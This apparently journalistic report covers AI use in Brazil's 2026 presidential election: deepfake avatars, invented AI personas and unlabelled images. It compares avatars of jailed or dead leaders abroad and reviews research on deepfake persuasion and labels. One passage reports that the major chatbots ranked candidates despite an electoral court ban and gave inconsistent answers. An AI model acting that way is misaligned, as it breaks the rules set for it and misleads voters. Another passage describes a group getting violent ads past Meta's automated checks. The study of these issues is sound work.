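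Another invented woman, "Dona Maria", appeared online for much longer. She is an elderly Black woman who complains about the PT and the left in short videos. Daniel Cristiano, a digital creator who supports Bolsonaro, made her with AI. By April 2026, one Dona Maria account had 730,000 followers on Instagram, another had 261,100 followers and two million likes on TikTok, and a third had 28,000 subscribers on YouTube.

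The PT asked the electoral court to order the account deleted, calling it "a clear political tool" for spreading falsehoods anonymously. The court did not order its removal, but TikTok and Instagram deleted the content themselves. Cristiano immediately opened new accounts. Days before the runoff, Panamerican Dispatch found two small TikTok accounts still reposting the videos, though most of the rest was gone.

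Rafaela Ferreira, a project manager at the Institute for Research on Internet and Society, told the publication that Dona Maria's makers had chosen her features so that working-class viewers would identify with her. She thought the character's age also helped, because people tend to see older women and men as wiser. The TikTok account described itself as "AI-generated" but also as "the voice of the Brazilian people". In one video, Dona Maria said she gave a voice to poor Brazilians whom television ignores.

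Dona Maria raises a different problem from the avatar because Jair Bolsonaro did support Flávio, while she has no opinions. Viewers who know she is synthetic may still think she is typical of a large group of voters, and a label doesn't show whether she is.

The clearest case of missing disclosure came on 13 October. Eduarda Campopiano, who was about to take a seat in a state assembly, posted on X an AI-generated image of a Black woman cleaning a street in São Paulo. She presented it as the aftermath of a large PT demonstration on Avenida Paulista three days earlier, and asked who had to clean up after people who claim to defend workers. The post had no AI label and reached two million views. Ferreira noted that PT supporters really had made graffiti, but that the cleaner did not exist. She thought the image stirred up a false division between Black workers and white PT supporters.

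These examples all favoured Flávio or attacked his opponents, but the left also used AI, as in the football video by the PT congressman Lindbergh Farias. Panamerican Dispatch set out to describe pro-Bolsonaro material and picked striking cases, so its article can't be used to judge which side used AI more.

The numbers also don't show how many Brazilians the content reached. They come from the platforms' own counters, which record plays or followers, and one person can watch a video several times, follow the same character on two platforms, or live outside Brazil. The counts also don't measure whether anyone believed the content or how much other AI material was circulating.

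### Chatbots and advertisements

Some of the AI in the campaign came from companies that weren't promoting a candidate. The electoral court had banned chatbots from recommending or ranking candidates, but researchers who tested the major models found that most of them ranked candidates in nearly every instance, Orr Bueno reported. The chatbots did not consistently rely on official sources, and their answers changed with the wording of the question. Anyone could see the avatar's speech, but fact-checkers can't see what a chatbot has told other people because each user sees only their own conversation.

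The campaign group Eko tested Meta's advertising system and found that it approved ads that broke the company's rules and Brazilian election law. One called for a repeat of the attack of 8 January 2023, and another incited violence against a member of Congress. Others celebrated an official endorsement from Donald Trump that Flávio had not received, or portrayed Jair Bolsonaro as a political prisoner.

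Eko's test of Meta's checks suggests that anyone willing to buy an ad could easily evade the rules, but it isn't evidence of what the parties paid for.

### How far did the electoral court's rules reach?

It is unclear how most of the other deepfake cases ended after the September judgment. But the AI material that spread in October shows where the court's definition of an unlawful deepfake would probably be hard to apply.

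The dancing woman may fit that definition better than the avatar does. The definition includes fictitious people, and she didn't begin by telling viewers that she was a simulation. A judge would still have to decide whether she was realistic enough and whether the videos counted as electoral propaganda. The second question is harder to answer for a supporter's dance video than for a party's advertisement.

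The deepfake ban covers audio and video but not still pictures, so Campopiano's post falls under different rules. Its obvious breach was the missing label, which could bring a fine of $1,000 to $6,000, according to Panamerican Dispatch. The court could also have considered the separate ban on harmful falsehoods, but the parties could have disputed how false the picture was, because it combined a real protest and real graffiti with an invented cleaner.

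The 72-hour rule applied twice, from about 1 to 5 October and from 22 to 26 October. Campopiano posted between the two periods. During either period, the rule would have banned new videos of the dancing woman that showed Flávio, even with a label, because it protects the image of candidates and public figures. Dona Maria is an invented voter, so a new video of her might have been allowed unless it also used the image, voice or words of a real politician.

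### The results

Flávio won the first round by about 2.2 million votes, but Lula won the runoff by 4.4 million. Lula received 64,256,232 votes and Flávio 59,826,041, according to *Por unanimidade, TSE aprova contas da campanha de Lula e Alckmin* (Abrão, 2026). Lula was the first presidential candidate since the military dictatorship ended in 1985 to win the runoff after coming second in the first round, according to *Lula da Silva gana las elecciones presidenciales en Brasil tras una remontada* (Sandoval, 2026).

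Flávio lost with 48.2% of the vote, slightly less than the 49.1% his father received when he lost to the same opponent in 2022.

### What happened to Flávio's challenge?

Flávio refused to concede on the night of the runoff and said he would ask the courts to annul the election. His complaint was about a two-hour extension of voting, not AI. Supreme Court justice Cristiano Zanin had granted the extension that day at the request of Lula's campaign, which cited incidents involving the transport of voters in several cities. The late decision led to chaos at some polling places, the AP reported in PBS News' *Incumbent Lula is declared winner of Brazil's election as Bolsonaro rejects results* (2026).

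The extension applied where voting machines were still open, and Flávio argued that it treated voters unequally, according to Senado Notícias' *Flávio Bolsonaro contesta resultado da eleição e anuncia pedido de anulação* (2026). Flávio's supporters had other reasons to distrust the judge, Zanin, who had been Lula's defence lawyer before Lula appointed him to the court and was one of the four justices who voted to convict Jair Bolsonaro.

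Imirante's *Ministros do TSE avaliam que pedido de Flávio Bolsonaro para anular eleição* (2026) reported that members of the electoral court did not think the extension had changed the result. The margin supports them, since the extra two hours could have decided the election only if Lula had led by more than 4.4 million votes among late voters. Flávio's complaint that it was unfair to change the closing time on election day was more reasonable than his demand for annulment.

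*Flávio pedirá cassação da chapa de Lula e evita falar em anulação* (Grandi, 2026) reports that Flávio gave up the demand the next day, after even some of his allies reacted badly to it. In a statement, he said the election was over. He then announced a suit accusing Lula's ticket of abuse of economic power and asking the electoral court to remove it. The same type of suit led to his father's ban from office in 2023. The same day, Moraes ordered Flávio to hand in his passports within 24 hours because of a supposed risk that he would leave the country while facing three Supreme Court inquiries. Flávio said he would comply and had never thought of leaving.

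The PL also recognised Lula's victory on 26 October, in a note signed by its president, Valdemar Costa Neto (Aquino, 2026, *PL, partido de Flávio Bolsonaro, reconhece resultado da eleição*). The party's senators still said they would question the process and try to have the winning ticket annulled (Correio do Povo, 2026, *Partido de Flávio Bolsonaro reconhece resultado das eleições*). Two days later Kassio Nunes Marques, the electoral court's president, said that the vote had been normal and that the court would examine any challenges (Brito, 2026, *Presidente do TSE afirma que eleições transcorreram dentro da normalidade*).

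At the end of October, the two sides still had 18 legal cases against each other in the electoral courts, and these could take months or years to resolve (VEJA's *O ‘terceiro turno’ entre Lula e Flávio Bolsonaro no TSE* (2026)). The complaint about the avatar could in principle be one of them, if the September decision rejected only a request for an interim order.

On 4 December the electoral court approved the final vote totals and voted unanimously to approve Lula's campaign accounts. Prosecutors had recommended approving the accounts with reservations and making the campaign repay 394,800 of the 138.2 million reais it spent. The judges, including both of Jair Bolsonaro's appointees, found no irregularities, Abrão reported. The approval does not by itself decide a suit for abuse of economic power, and it is unclear whether Flávio has filed his. The court is due to certify Lula's victory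 on 10 December, and his new term begins on 5 January.

### Can the polls show whether the avatar helped?

The polls can't show whether the avatar won Flávio any votes. The Datafolha survey from 22 and 23 July, just before the convention, is the most useful starting point. The February figures come from a poll that Correio do Brasil mentioned.

| Date | Contest | Flávio | Lula | Share of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
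| February, poll | Runoff | 46.3% | 46.2% | All respondents |
| 22–23 July, Datafolha | First round | 32% | 40% | All respondents |
| 22–23 July, Datafolha | Runoff | 43% | 48% | All respondents |
| 4 October, result | First round | 47% | 45% | Valid votes |
| 25 October, result | Runoff | 48.2% | 51.8% | Valid votes |

After the avatar appeared, Flávio went from eight points behind Lula to two points ahead in the first-round contest. His share rose by 15 points, partly because polls include people who are undecided or plan to cast a blank vote, while the official percentages leave out blank and spoiled ballots. That difference in counting cannot explain why he overtook Lula.

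In Datafolha's July runoff poll, Flávio had about 47% and Lula 53%, excluding respondents who chose neither. Flávio then won 47% of valid votes in the first round and 48% in the runoff. By early October, he seems to have won over almost everyone who would have preferred him to Lula in July, including conservatives who had been considering other candidates.

Jair Bolsonaro's endorsement was supposed to have that effect, but as an election approaches, voters also usually abandon candidates who look unlikely to win. The figures fit both explanations, and the avatar was only one of several ways voters could learn whom the former president supported.

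By 30 July, Correio do Brasil had reported that Lula's lead had grown since the February tie. This doesn't show that the avatar backfired, because the report came out within five days of the convention and the pollster may have done some or all of the interviews before anyone had seen the video.

Ordinary polls would probably have missed the avatar's effect even if it had persuaded one voter in a hundred, which would be a lot for a 46-second video. If two polls of about 2,000 people each had been taken just before and after the convention, random sampling alone could have changed a candidate's measured share by up to about three points between them. Each poll would have needed almost 19,000 respondents to reduce that to one point.

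A larger sample would not solve the other problem, which is that too much else happened at the same time:

- The dispute over the letter of 11 July was still recent.
- The convention also featured real allies and relatives, so any rise in support could have come from them.
- News coverage of the court disputes over the avatar may have reached more people than the video did.
- By 30 July, Lula's campaign had accused Flávio of belonging to a disinformation network, and Flávio had declined to appear in person for police questioning in a slander case. The government had also announced more spending on climate measures.
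- During the official campaign, the parties had free broadcasting time.
- After the first round, Meta admitted that "technical issues" had limited the reach of Lula's campaign on Facebook and Instagram, according to Panamerican Dispatch.

Separating the avatar's effect from all this would take an experiment that showed the video to some voters at random and not to others. Even a poll that asked people whether they had seen it would not have been enough, because most people who watched a PL convention on YouTube probably supported Flávio already.

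## Have other absent leaders campaigned through AI?

Absent politicians had campaigned through AI before the PL's convention. Imran Khan of Pakistan addressed voters from prison in a cloned voice in 2023, and an Indonesian party used AI to make a dead president ask for votes in 2024. The detained mayor of Albania's capital also campaigned through AI, ten weeks after the convention. The precedent Flávio's lawyers cited to the electoral court was the PT's 2018 campaign in Brazil, which used Lula's image while he was in prison but did not involve AI.

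### Lula in 2018

Lula went to prison in Curitiba in April 2018, after an appeals court upheld his conviction for corruption. The PT registered him as its presidential candidate anyway. On 1 September the electoral court (TSE) rejected his candidacy by six votes to one, under a law that keeps people off the ballot once an appeals court has upheld certain convictions. The court gave the party ten days to replace him, and his running mate, Fernando Haddad, took over on 11 September.

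The court let Lula remain in the PT's advertising, but the party could no longer present him as a candidate, and judges stopped broadcasts that still did. He could appear as a supporter of Haddad, and Brazilian election law lets supporters fill up to a quarter of each broadcast. The PT used photographs, footage and voice recordings from before his arrest. Lula also wrote letters. On the day Haddad became the candidate, an ally read one aloud outside the police building in Curitiba. In it, Lula asked his voters to choose Haddad.

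Lula could not record anything new because the judge supervising his imprisonment had refused to let him make campaign videos or address the PT's convention by video link. Old recordings can show whom a leader admires, but unlike an avatar, they can't be used to comment on events after his arrest. This is the main weakness in the comparison made by Flávio's lawyers.

Lula's letter helps their side more. It was public and openly sought votes, and no court is known to have punished him for it, whereas Flávio lost his visiting rights for reading out a similar one in July 2026. The legal reason for the difference was that Lula's conviction was not yet final in 2018, so he still had his political rights, while Moraes cited the suspension of Bolsonaro's. Still, Bolsonaro's supporters could understandably find the two outcomes inconsistent.

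### Imran Khan's notes from prison

Imran Khan lost office as Pakistan's prime minister in a no-confidence vote in April 2022 and had been in jail since August 2023. His party, Pakistan Tehreek-e-Insaf (PTI), could not hold public rallies, and state censors had banned him from radio and television, according to DW's *Pakistani ex-PM Imran Khan uses AI 'voice clone' from jail* (2023). On the night of 17 December 2023, the party held a five-hour rally online instead. It ended with a four-minute speech in a synthetic copy of Khan's voice.

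The party was open about where the words came from. Dawn's *Ex-PM Imran uses AI voice clone to campaign from jail* (2023) reported that Khan sent a shorthand script out through his lawyers and the party expanded it in his usual rhetorical style. An ElevenLabs tool then turned the text into speech. Khan therefore did more than approve a finished draft, but he did not write the full text, and listeners could not tell which phrases were his.

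The speech said that Khan's determination was strong and that party members were being kidnapped, and it urged supporters to turn out in large numbers. It played over old footage and still images. A caption that appeared at intervals described the sound as the "AI voice of Imran Khan based on his notes", which told viewers that the voice was synthetic and that Khan had supplied the material. The disclosure in the Bolsonaro video covered only the first point.

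The PTI's version was less clear in another way, because it mixed synthetic speech with genuine recordings. Azhar Mashwani, who handled social media for Khan, told Dawn that the start and end were in Khan's real voice. Dawn's *PTI blazes a trail with novel use of artificial intelligence* (2023) quotes him as putting the clone's likeness at 60 to 65 per cent and saying this "made people believe that Mr Khan actually delivered the speech". That is an odd claim to make about a labelled video, and Mashwani did not explain how he had measured the likeness. A business manager in Lahore called the speech unconvincing and its grammar strange, though he credited the party for trying.

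Dawn put the audience for the whole rally at more than 4.5 million across Facebook, X and YouTube. Khan's speech came at the end, so the number who heard it may be far lower.

The PTI used an ElevenLabs tool to clone its jailed leader's voice from existing samples of his speech. That example makes José Jance Marques's argument about the Brazilian case look much weaker. Marques, the AI researcher, had argued that Bolsonaro must have taken part because services such as ElevenLabs check identities live. The company may, however, have tightened its checks since 2023.

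No Pakistani authority is known to have penalised the party for using AI. The network monitor NetBlocks found that social media was restricted for seven hours that night, and thought the pattern was consistent with earlier censorship of Khan. The telecommunications regulator said it was investigating but that access appeared normal overall, and the information minister said he knew nothing about it. If officials did interfere, they probably wanted to stop the rally regardless of whether a person or an AI was speaking.

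Khan used the clone again in the general election of February 2024. The journalist Scott Nover wrote that Khan, disqualified by his conviction, spent months urging voters to elect allies who were running as independents. Those allies won more seats than any other group, but his two main rivals were already planning a coalition. Khan and his rival Nawaz Sharif both claimed to have won, and the clone delivered Khan's victory speech. Fortune (2024) reported that the AI videos generally came from Khan's notes and written scripts. It is less certain how much of the victory speech he wrote, since it had to respond to the results within days.

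Around the same election, somebody also circulated a deepfake of Khan announcing that his party was boycotting the vote (Ong, 2024, *Deepfakes in an election year*). This was a much more harmful use of his likeness because it could have kept his supporters at home. They had heard the party's clone, so they knew that an AI-generated Khan could deliver a real message. They could judge the boycott video only by whether it came from the party's accounts, not by whether it was AI.

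Something similar happened to Zaldy Co, a former Philippine congressman at the centre of a scandal over flood-control spending. In April 2026, Facebook users shared a video message, supposedly from the Czech Republic, in which he appeared to say he was ready to reveal everything he knew. VERA Files' *FACT CHECK* (2026) found that the clip was AI-generated and that Co had not published it on any platform. An absent politician is a convenient subject for a fake because people expect to hear from him by video and few can check with him.

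### Erion Veliaj, mayor from a cell

The closest case in time involves Erion Veliaj, the mayor of Tirana. Anti-corruption prosecutors in Albania allege that he and his wife took roughly €1 million in bribes and city money, which they both deny. He has been in custody since February 2025 and has not been convicted. On 6 October 2026, his official Instagram account posted a four-minute AI video. *Tirana mayor Erion Veliaj uses AI avatar to address voters from jail* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the video in detail.

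Veliaj's avatar sat in front of the flags of Albania and Tirana, thanked residents at the start of the school year, and said "I cannot send this greeting except through artificial intelligence." It called his detention "hostage-taking". Most of the video was about nurseries and schools the city had built since he took office in 2015, and near the end the avatar promised free school lunches. The synthetic passages alternated with archive footage, according to Il Post's *Il sindaco di Tirana parla agli elettori con l'intelligenza artificiale* (2026). That mixture would make the video a deepfake by the test Flávio's lawyers proposed, although it was as open about using AI as the Bolsonaro video.

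The post also carried a written label. IBTimes UK's *Albanian Mayor Leads From Prison With Help From an AI Avatar* (2026) attributed the label to Instagram, so the platform, rather than the mayor, may have added it.

Veliaj was still legally the mayor of Tirana. The city council had voted to remove him in 2025, but the Constitutional Court reinstated him that November. Prime Minister Edi Rama, a fellow Socialist Party member, called the result an absurd impasse and said the capital could not be "a body without a head", according to Vox News' *Rama calls the court's decision that reinstated Erion Veliaj a SCANDAL* (2025). The avatar, which said Veliaj would keep working from his cell, was partly a response to this complaint.

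A second AI video made the claim more specific. It announced on 6 November that Veliaj had that day approved plans for 15 new nurseries and kindergartens, bringing the number built or planned under him to 130, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Më mbajnë në paraburgim politik prej 20 muajsh*. Bolsonaro's avatar asked people to support a candidate, while Veliaj's told residents about an official decision, so they would need to know that he had really made it.

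He was very probably behind the videos. Both went out in his name, the first on his official account, and he is not known to have disowned either. He had also been posting from detention before he used an avatar. The Albanian outlet Politiko described a series of humorous TikTok videos, including one that called his arrest "a legendary film", during a one-year TikTok ban imposed by his own party's government. But it is unclear who wrote the avatar's scripts, who produced the videos, and how his instructions left the prison.

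Albanian media compared the first video to Khan's speeches. That video drew a backlash, and the second drew mockery. Cani (2026) joked in *Veliaj si "Diella" i thur lavde vetes nga qelia* that a prison cell could now serve as an ultramodern television studio, and asked how many of the 130 nurseries had children in them. The title likens Veliaj to Diella, an AI "minister" that Rama's government created in 2025, supposedly to reduce corruption in public contracts.

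No court or election body is known to have acted against the videos. In late October, between the two videos, the prison service moved Veliaj to a prison in Fier. The second video appeared within about ten days of the move. There is no evidence that the avatar was the reason for the transfer, though the timing invites suspicion. The prisons directorate cited security and said that it had carried out 24 transfers between 16 and 27 October, according to Gazeta Shqip's *Transferimi i Erion Veliajt në burgun e Fierit, reagon Drejtoria e Burgjeve*. It also said that the transfer order was a state secret, which makes its explanation hard to check.

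### Suharto's endorsement after his death

On 8 January 2024, five weeks before Indonesia's general election, Golkar party deputy chairman Erwin Aksa uploaded a three-minute deepfake of Suharto, who had died in 2008, according to *Countenancing Disinformation* (2024), a paper on AI and historical images. Suharto, a general who came to power during the mass violence of the mid-1960s, had ruled Indonesia for 32 years, and Golkar was the party through which he governed.

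The synthetic Suharto gave his name and former office, then invited viewers "to elect representatives of the people from Golkar", according to BenarNews' *Fake Suharto video fuels debate on AI use in Indonesian election campaign*. This appeal was more explicit than anything in the Bolsonaro video. Aksa said the aim was to remind people how important their votes were. The clip had more than 4.7 million views on X and had spread to other platforms by the time Heather Chen wrote about it for CNN. It was one of many AI-generated images, videos and recordings that went viral during the campaign, according to Muhtadi and Wihardja (2024).

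Hardly anyone could have believed that Suharto had recorded the message, since he was well known and had been dead for almost 16 years. The problem was that Golkar decided he would have endorsed it. He never said what he thought of the Golkar of 2024, which had competed in democratic elections for a quarter of a century after his fall. Flávio's campaign at least had a recent letter in which his father backed him.

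Some Indonesian activists asked the election commission to regulate AI in campaigns, but nobody is known to have been penalized for the video. The video would probably have been unlawful in Brazil, even under the narrower definition of a deepfake that the electoral court adopted in September 2026. That definition covers dead people, and a party official who asks the public for votes on social media would find it hard to argue that he was addressing a closed meeting.

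### Yoon Suk Yeol and his double

Yoon, the conservative candidate in South Korea's presidential election of March 2022, was free to campaign in person, and he helped to make his own avatar. He read out about 3,000 sentences over 20 hours of recording, according to the AFP report *Deepfake democracy*. *AI for President* notes that the company DeepBrain AI used the footage to build "AI Yoon".

Yoon had therefore clearly consented to the likeness, but he did not write what it said. The public sent in questions, and a team of three people in their twenties and thirties wrote the answers, sometimes in half an hour. The party leader, Lee Jun-seok, screened them, according to the Korea Economic Institute. When a user asked whether AI Yoon would save the sitting president or the rival candidate from drowning, it wished them both luck. Seven million people visited the website where users could question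 it.

The avatar could also do things the real Yoon could not. It did not shake its head from side to side, a habit people mocked him for. A picture in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026) shows it delivering congratulations at an event in Jeonju in January 2022. The campaign also texted clips with regional messages to supporters around the country.

AI Yoon's answers could be misleading even though viewers knew they were watching AI. When asked about claims that Yoon had accepted improper gifts of fruit from a construction company while he was a prosecutor, AI Yoon replied that he was "not beholden to persimmons and melons". The campaign later had to admit that he had accepted some gifts. Staff had written the misleading answer as a joke, so Yoon could attribute it to them even though it was delivered with his face.

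South Korea's National Election Commission was slow to take a position on campaigning through AI. In December 2021 an official said it was hard to judge whether this was legal without knowing how candidates would use the technology, according to The Korea Times (2021). Koo's *‘AI Election Campaigning, Restriction’ Issue* reported that the commission thought any restriction should depend on the effect on public opinion and electoral fairness, and left that decision to the National Assembly. On 11 January 2022 the commission allowed AI candidates as long as they did not spread misinformation and every clip carried a mark showing that they were not real. The country has since banned deepfake campaign videos close to elections, even labelled ones.

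The party of Yoon's main opponent, Lee Jae-myung, told Yoon to "stop hiding behind his avatar". Lee's campaign then launched its own avatar, which presented 226 sets of local promises.

Yoon's consent to one avatar also left open who else could use his likeness. After he became president, but before the local elections of June 2022, a deepfake showed him endorsing a candidate for head of Namhae County (The Korea Times, 2024). South Korean presidents must stay neutral in elections, so he could not lawfully have made the endorsement in person. This is similar to the Brazilian problem, although Yoon was restricted by his office rather than by a conviction.

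### How the cases compare

The table includes Lula as the case without AI. "None known" in the last column means that no known penalty or ruling was aimed at the use of the leader's likeness.

| Leader | Alive? | Legal restriction | Consent | Author of the words | Disclosure | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lula, 2018 (no AI) | Yes | In prison, off the ballot, no new recordings | Yes | Lula | Not needed | Court allowed him as a supporter, not as a candidate |
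| Yoon, 2022 | Yes | None | Yes, he recorded the training footage | Campaign staff | Yes | Commission required a mark on every clip |
| Khan, 2023–24 | Yes | In prison, disqualified, banned from broadcasting | Yes, according to his party | Party staff, from Khan's notes | Caption at intervals in the December speech | None known |
| Suharto, 2024 | No | None | Impossible | Golkar | None in the quoted speech | None known |
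| Bolsonaro, July 2026 | Yes | House arrest, no political manifestos "including by third parties" | No, according to his lawyers | Unknown, apparently the campaign | Spoken at the start, plus labels and a watermark according to the defence | Moraes questioned his lawyers, and the electoral court declined to punish the campaign |
| Veliaj, October–November 2026 | Yes | In custody awaiting trial | Very probably | Unclear | Spoken at the start of the October video, plus a written label | None known |

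Much of what drew attention to the Bolsonaro video in July had been done before. Khan had already spoken from prison through AI, and both he and Lula had asked their supporters to back someone else. Yoon's staff had written his avatar's lines. The Bolsonaro video's disclosure was, if anything, better than usual, because it came first and was plainly worded.

Bolsonaro is the only living leader in the table whose side said he had not authorised the use of his likeness. If his lawyers told the truth, the way his avatar's message was made resembles Suharto's case more than Khan's. Unlike Suharto, however, Bolsonaro could have disowned the speech, through his lawyers, when they answered Moraes four days later. As far as is known, they denied that he had approved the video but did not object to its contents.

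Moraes's order helps explain this. It was meant to stop Bolsonaro from speaking to voters, and it was stricter than any known restriction in the other cases. Khan's party could add a caption saying that the speech came from his notes, which made it more credible and led to no known punishment for him. The same caption in São Paulo might have sent Bolsonaro back to a cell. The order therefore gave the campaign a strong reason to keep him out of the process, or at least to say that it had. If the campaign did keep him out, voters heard a speech in his voice that he had never seen.

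Brazil's official scrutiny was also unusual. Pakistan, Indonesia and Albania are not known to have examined the legality of their avatars, and South Korea's commission issued general guidance. In Brazil, a Supreme Court justice and the full electoral court both took up a single 46-second video. This is partly because Brazilian courts have so much power over campaigns, and partly because Brazil already had a rule against synthetic likenesses "even with authorization". Under that rule, the consent that Khan and Yoon gave would not by itself have protected their campaigns.

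## Do such avatars change votes, and does a label matter?

A single avatar video is very unlikely to decide a presidential election, and the PL's video almost certainly had far too little effect to decide this one. Experiments suggest that telling viewers a video is synthetic weakens its influence without removing it, and that a label can make viewers trust the candidate somewhat less. This evidence is indirect, because researchers have mostly tested fakes that damage a politician or advertisements for invented candidates, while the Bolsonaro avatar praised a real candidate and began by saying it was artificial.

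The avatar could have affected voters in three ways. They might have wrongly believed that Bolsonaro had recorded the message. They might have known that he hadn't and still responded to his endorsement, much as they would to a letter or a poster. Or they might have responded to news about the dispute without watching the video. The opening disclosure made the false belief unlikely, so any effect would have come mainly from the endorsement and the publicity.

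### Does a fake have to fool people?

Early research on political deepfakes was mostly about deception. In autumn 2020, researchers ran two survey experiments with a nationally representative sample of 5,724 people. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, they found little evidence that deepfakes were uniquely good at fooling voters. The deepfakes made people think worse of the politician, but so did other fake news and ordinary attack ads. The tools have improved so much since 2020 that the result is weak evidence of how convincing a fake can be now.

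Later experiments found that a fake can do damage even when people doubt it. For *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026), Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021. Some watched a genuine political speech, and others watched a fake in which the American Democrat Nancy Pelosi sympathised with the Capitol rioters or a moderate Dutch politician attacked immigration.

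Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reported that participants found the deepfakes much less believable than the real speeches but still liked the politicians less afterwards. Fact-checks made people believe the videos even less but did not repair the politicians' reputations. The damage had mostly faded by the end of the week. The American participants did not become more sympathetic to the riot. *Beyond Credibility*, an online experiment with 802 people, also found that a deepfake harmed views of a politician even though participants rated it as not very credible.

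This is a reason not to assume the disclosure made the avatar harmless or useless. But Hameleers and colleagues deliberately chose statements that contradicted what the politicians stood for, and the politicians' own supporters reacted most strongly. Bolsonaro's avatar said what nearly everyone expected him to say, so viewers had much less to react to.

It is also unclear how much a face and a voice add to the words. In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) tested invented scandals on 2,085 people and found that fake videos hurt an innocent politician's image and made people less willing to vote for that politician, while text-only fakes did not. Crudely edited videos worked as well as AI-generated ones. An Irish experiment compared text, audio and video versions of fake stories about two party leaders, and the deepfakes may have been no more effective than text, according to PsyPost's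 *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*. If the Irish result is closer to the truth, the avatar may have added little to Bolsonaro's letter.

Researchers at Utah Valley University came closer to testing ordinary persuasion. They asked 632 Americans how they would vote on a fictional ballot initiative, then showed each of them one of four videos, in which a real or AI-generated speaker argued for or against it. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports that the synthetic videos changed opinions as effectively as the real ones. With about 158 people per video, though, the study could easily have missed a modest difference. The participants also knew nothing about the initiative beforehand, whereas Brazilians had known the Bolsonaros for years.

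### What if viewers know it is fake?

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments on whether people can disregard a video after being told it is a deepfake. Two were run in the United States, with 175 and 275 participants, and one in the United Kingdom, with 223.

In the first two, participants watched a one-minute clip of a fictional local official who seemed to admit on hidden camera in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some had first read a warning that this particular video was a deepfake. A control group watched a version in which the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession. Everyone then rated whether the official was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes").

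In the second experiment, people who saw the deepfake without a warning gave an average rating of 2.14, compared with 0.62 among those who had read the warning and −0.29 in the control group. The warning therefore removed a little over 60% of the video's effect, though this estimate is rough because each group had between 34 and 48 people. In the first experiment, the warned group and the control group differed by almost a full standard deviation, which is a large effect.

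The third experiment used technology closer to the avatar's. The researchers used a three-minute recording of an actor to generate a video of her as a vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat. The table gives the share of participants who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

| Experiment | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, specific warning | Control, confession inaudible |
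|---|---|---|---|
| 1, bribery | Not tested | 53.3% (40 of 75) | 12.0% (12 of 100) |
| 2, bribery | 86.5% (32 of 37) | 47.1% (16 of 34) | 10.4% (5 of 48) |
| 3, eating meat | 87.5% (49 of 56) | 56.0% (28 of 50) | Not tested |

Some participants may have distrusted the warning, but that explains only part of the result. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who read the warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, and 28 of those 52 still used the video to conclude that the official was guilty.

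A more serious problem is that the official didn't exist, so participants had to judge him from the deepfake alone. Some may have answered as they would about a film, where viewers can say that a character committed murder while knowing that an actor played the part. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this in participants' written explanations, but acknowledged that they couldn't rule it out.

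A viewer who believes a confession despite knowing it is fake is making a mistake. The avatar's endorsement is different because Jair Bolsonaro really did support Flávio, so a viewer could know the avatar was synthetic and reasonably treat it as a reminder of something true. The experiments are more relevant to the parts of the speech that nobody can trace to Bolsonaro, such as its exact complaint about his imprisonment. Some viewers may well remember those words as his, despite the disclosure.

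The source of a warning may matter too. In the experiments, the warning seemed to come from a social media platform, whereas the avatar's disclaimer was spoken in Bolsonaro's voice. Clark and Lewandowsky suggested testing different sources, because most participants who thought a video was fake cited flaws in the picture or sound, and far fewer cited the warning. As those flaws disappear, viewers will have to rely more on labels to recognize fakes.

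When Clark and Lewandowsky gave people a vaguer warning, saying only that deepfakes exist, those who then watched the genuine video of the official became less sure of his guilt. The average rating fell from 2.18 to 1.49. A campaign that mixes avatars with real recordings, as the PL did at its convention, could similarly make viewers more doubtful about the real ones.

Giving viewers more reasons for doubt may not help much either. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* describes an experiment in which a fake witness accused someone of a crime. Warnings did not work better when the researchers also attacked the witness's credibility.

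### Do labels hurt the candidate who uses them?

Labels seem to make little difference to how persuasive written messages are. In one experiment, more than 1,500 Americans read arguments about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some of them that AI had written the text and others that a human expert had. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that 94.6% of these participants believed the label, but it did not significantly change how persuasive the message was. The messages moved people's views by almost 10 points with or without an AI label (Hedrih, 2026, *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*). Older people reacted somewhat more negatively to the AI label.

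A label can still make people trust a text less. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports an experiment in which a national probability sample of 3,861 people read a news article about a proposed policy. The AI label made readers consider the article less accurate but had limited other effects. The two results are compatible because people can think less of a source and still find its argument convincing.

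Candidates have more to lose from a label, because voters judge the person as well as the argument. In 2024, New York University researchers showed more than 1,000 people ads for fictional candidates, some with AI disclaimers. Participants rated candidates as less trustworthy and less appealing when their ads carried a disclaimer, according to Slashdot's *AI Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates, Study Finds*. Scott Brennen, who led the study, discussed it in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024).

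The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants found that viewers mistrusted ads more when they carried an AI disclaimer, even if the ads contained no AI, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. The researchers had put disclaimers on both real and fake videos, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. Political consultants have an interest in showing that disclosure rules do harm, but the result agrees with New York University's.

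These penalties may be much smaller for a well-known politician. When a candidate is fictional, the disclaimer is one of the few things participants know about them. Flávio's supporters and opponents already had many reasons for their opinions of him.

*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2026) reports a survey of 1,199 Americans in which 69% thought that using deepfakes deceptively for self-promotion violated campaign norms, and 57% thought the same of benign deepfakes. A disclosed avatar of a candidate's father probably falls between these categories. The researchers then told some of a group of 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents that candidates from one of the two parties had used AI to deceive voters, while a control group read nothing.

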